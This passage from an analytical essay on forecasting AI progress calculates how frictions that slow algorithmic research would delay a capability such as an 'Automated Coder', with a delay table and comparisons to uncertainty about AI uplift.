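Suppose a capability is 24 months away on the current trend, and a new friction then slows algorithmic progress by 20 per cent at all the leading companies. The delay depends on how much of overall progress comes from algorithms, because the friction does not slow the growth of training compute. If algorithms contribute a share s of progress and the friction slows algorithmic progress by a fraction f, the wait becomes 24/(1 − sf) months. If algorithms contribute half of progress, the overall pace falls by 10 per cent and the wait grows to about 27 months. If they contribute all of it, the wait grows to 30 months.

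Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies the same logic in reverse. For overall progress to double without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 times as fast if they contribute two thirds of progress, or 3 times as fast if they contribute half.

| Change in algorithmic progress | Algorithms are half of progress | Two thirds | All |
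|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 21.8 months | 21.2 months | 20 months |
| 10% slower | 25.3 months | 25.7 months | 26.7 months |
| 20% slower | 26.7 months | 27.7 months | 30 months |
| 40% slower | 30 months | 32.7 months | 40 months |

Only a severe friction would slow algorithmic progress by 20 per cent. At λ = 0.5, a company would have to waste an extra 36 per cent of its research effort (0.64^0.5 = 0.8). In the earlier example, worsening technical debt reduced output by 17 per cent. If all research effort fell by 17 per cent, algorithmic progress would slow by 9 per cent. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, this would add about one month to the 24-month forecast.

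The adjustment also depends on when the friction starts and how likely it is. If algorithms account for half of progress and the 20 per cent cut starts after a year, the wait is 25.3 months instead of 26.7. A forecaster who gives the friction a one in three chance of appearing should add less than a month on average.

The table probably overstates long delays, because it keeps algorithmic progress 20 per cent below trend throughout. If ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, the gap narrows, since a slower field has used up fewer easy ideas. Suppose algorithms normally double every six months, β is 0.5, and research effort keeps growing as before. Even if all progress comes from algorithms, the wait is about 27 months rather than 30. Feedback from AI has the opposite effect, because a company with worse algorithms has less capable AI researchers to help it catch up.

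Other uncertainties can move a forecast much further than friction can. In the simple uplift method, the Automated Coder is 21 months away if AI currently makes engineers twice as fast. It is 13 months away if AI makes them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, and 44 months away if AI makes them 1.04 times as fast, the lowest estimate from METR's trial. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence. A better measurement of current uplift would therefore help most forecasters more than a better estimate of friction.
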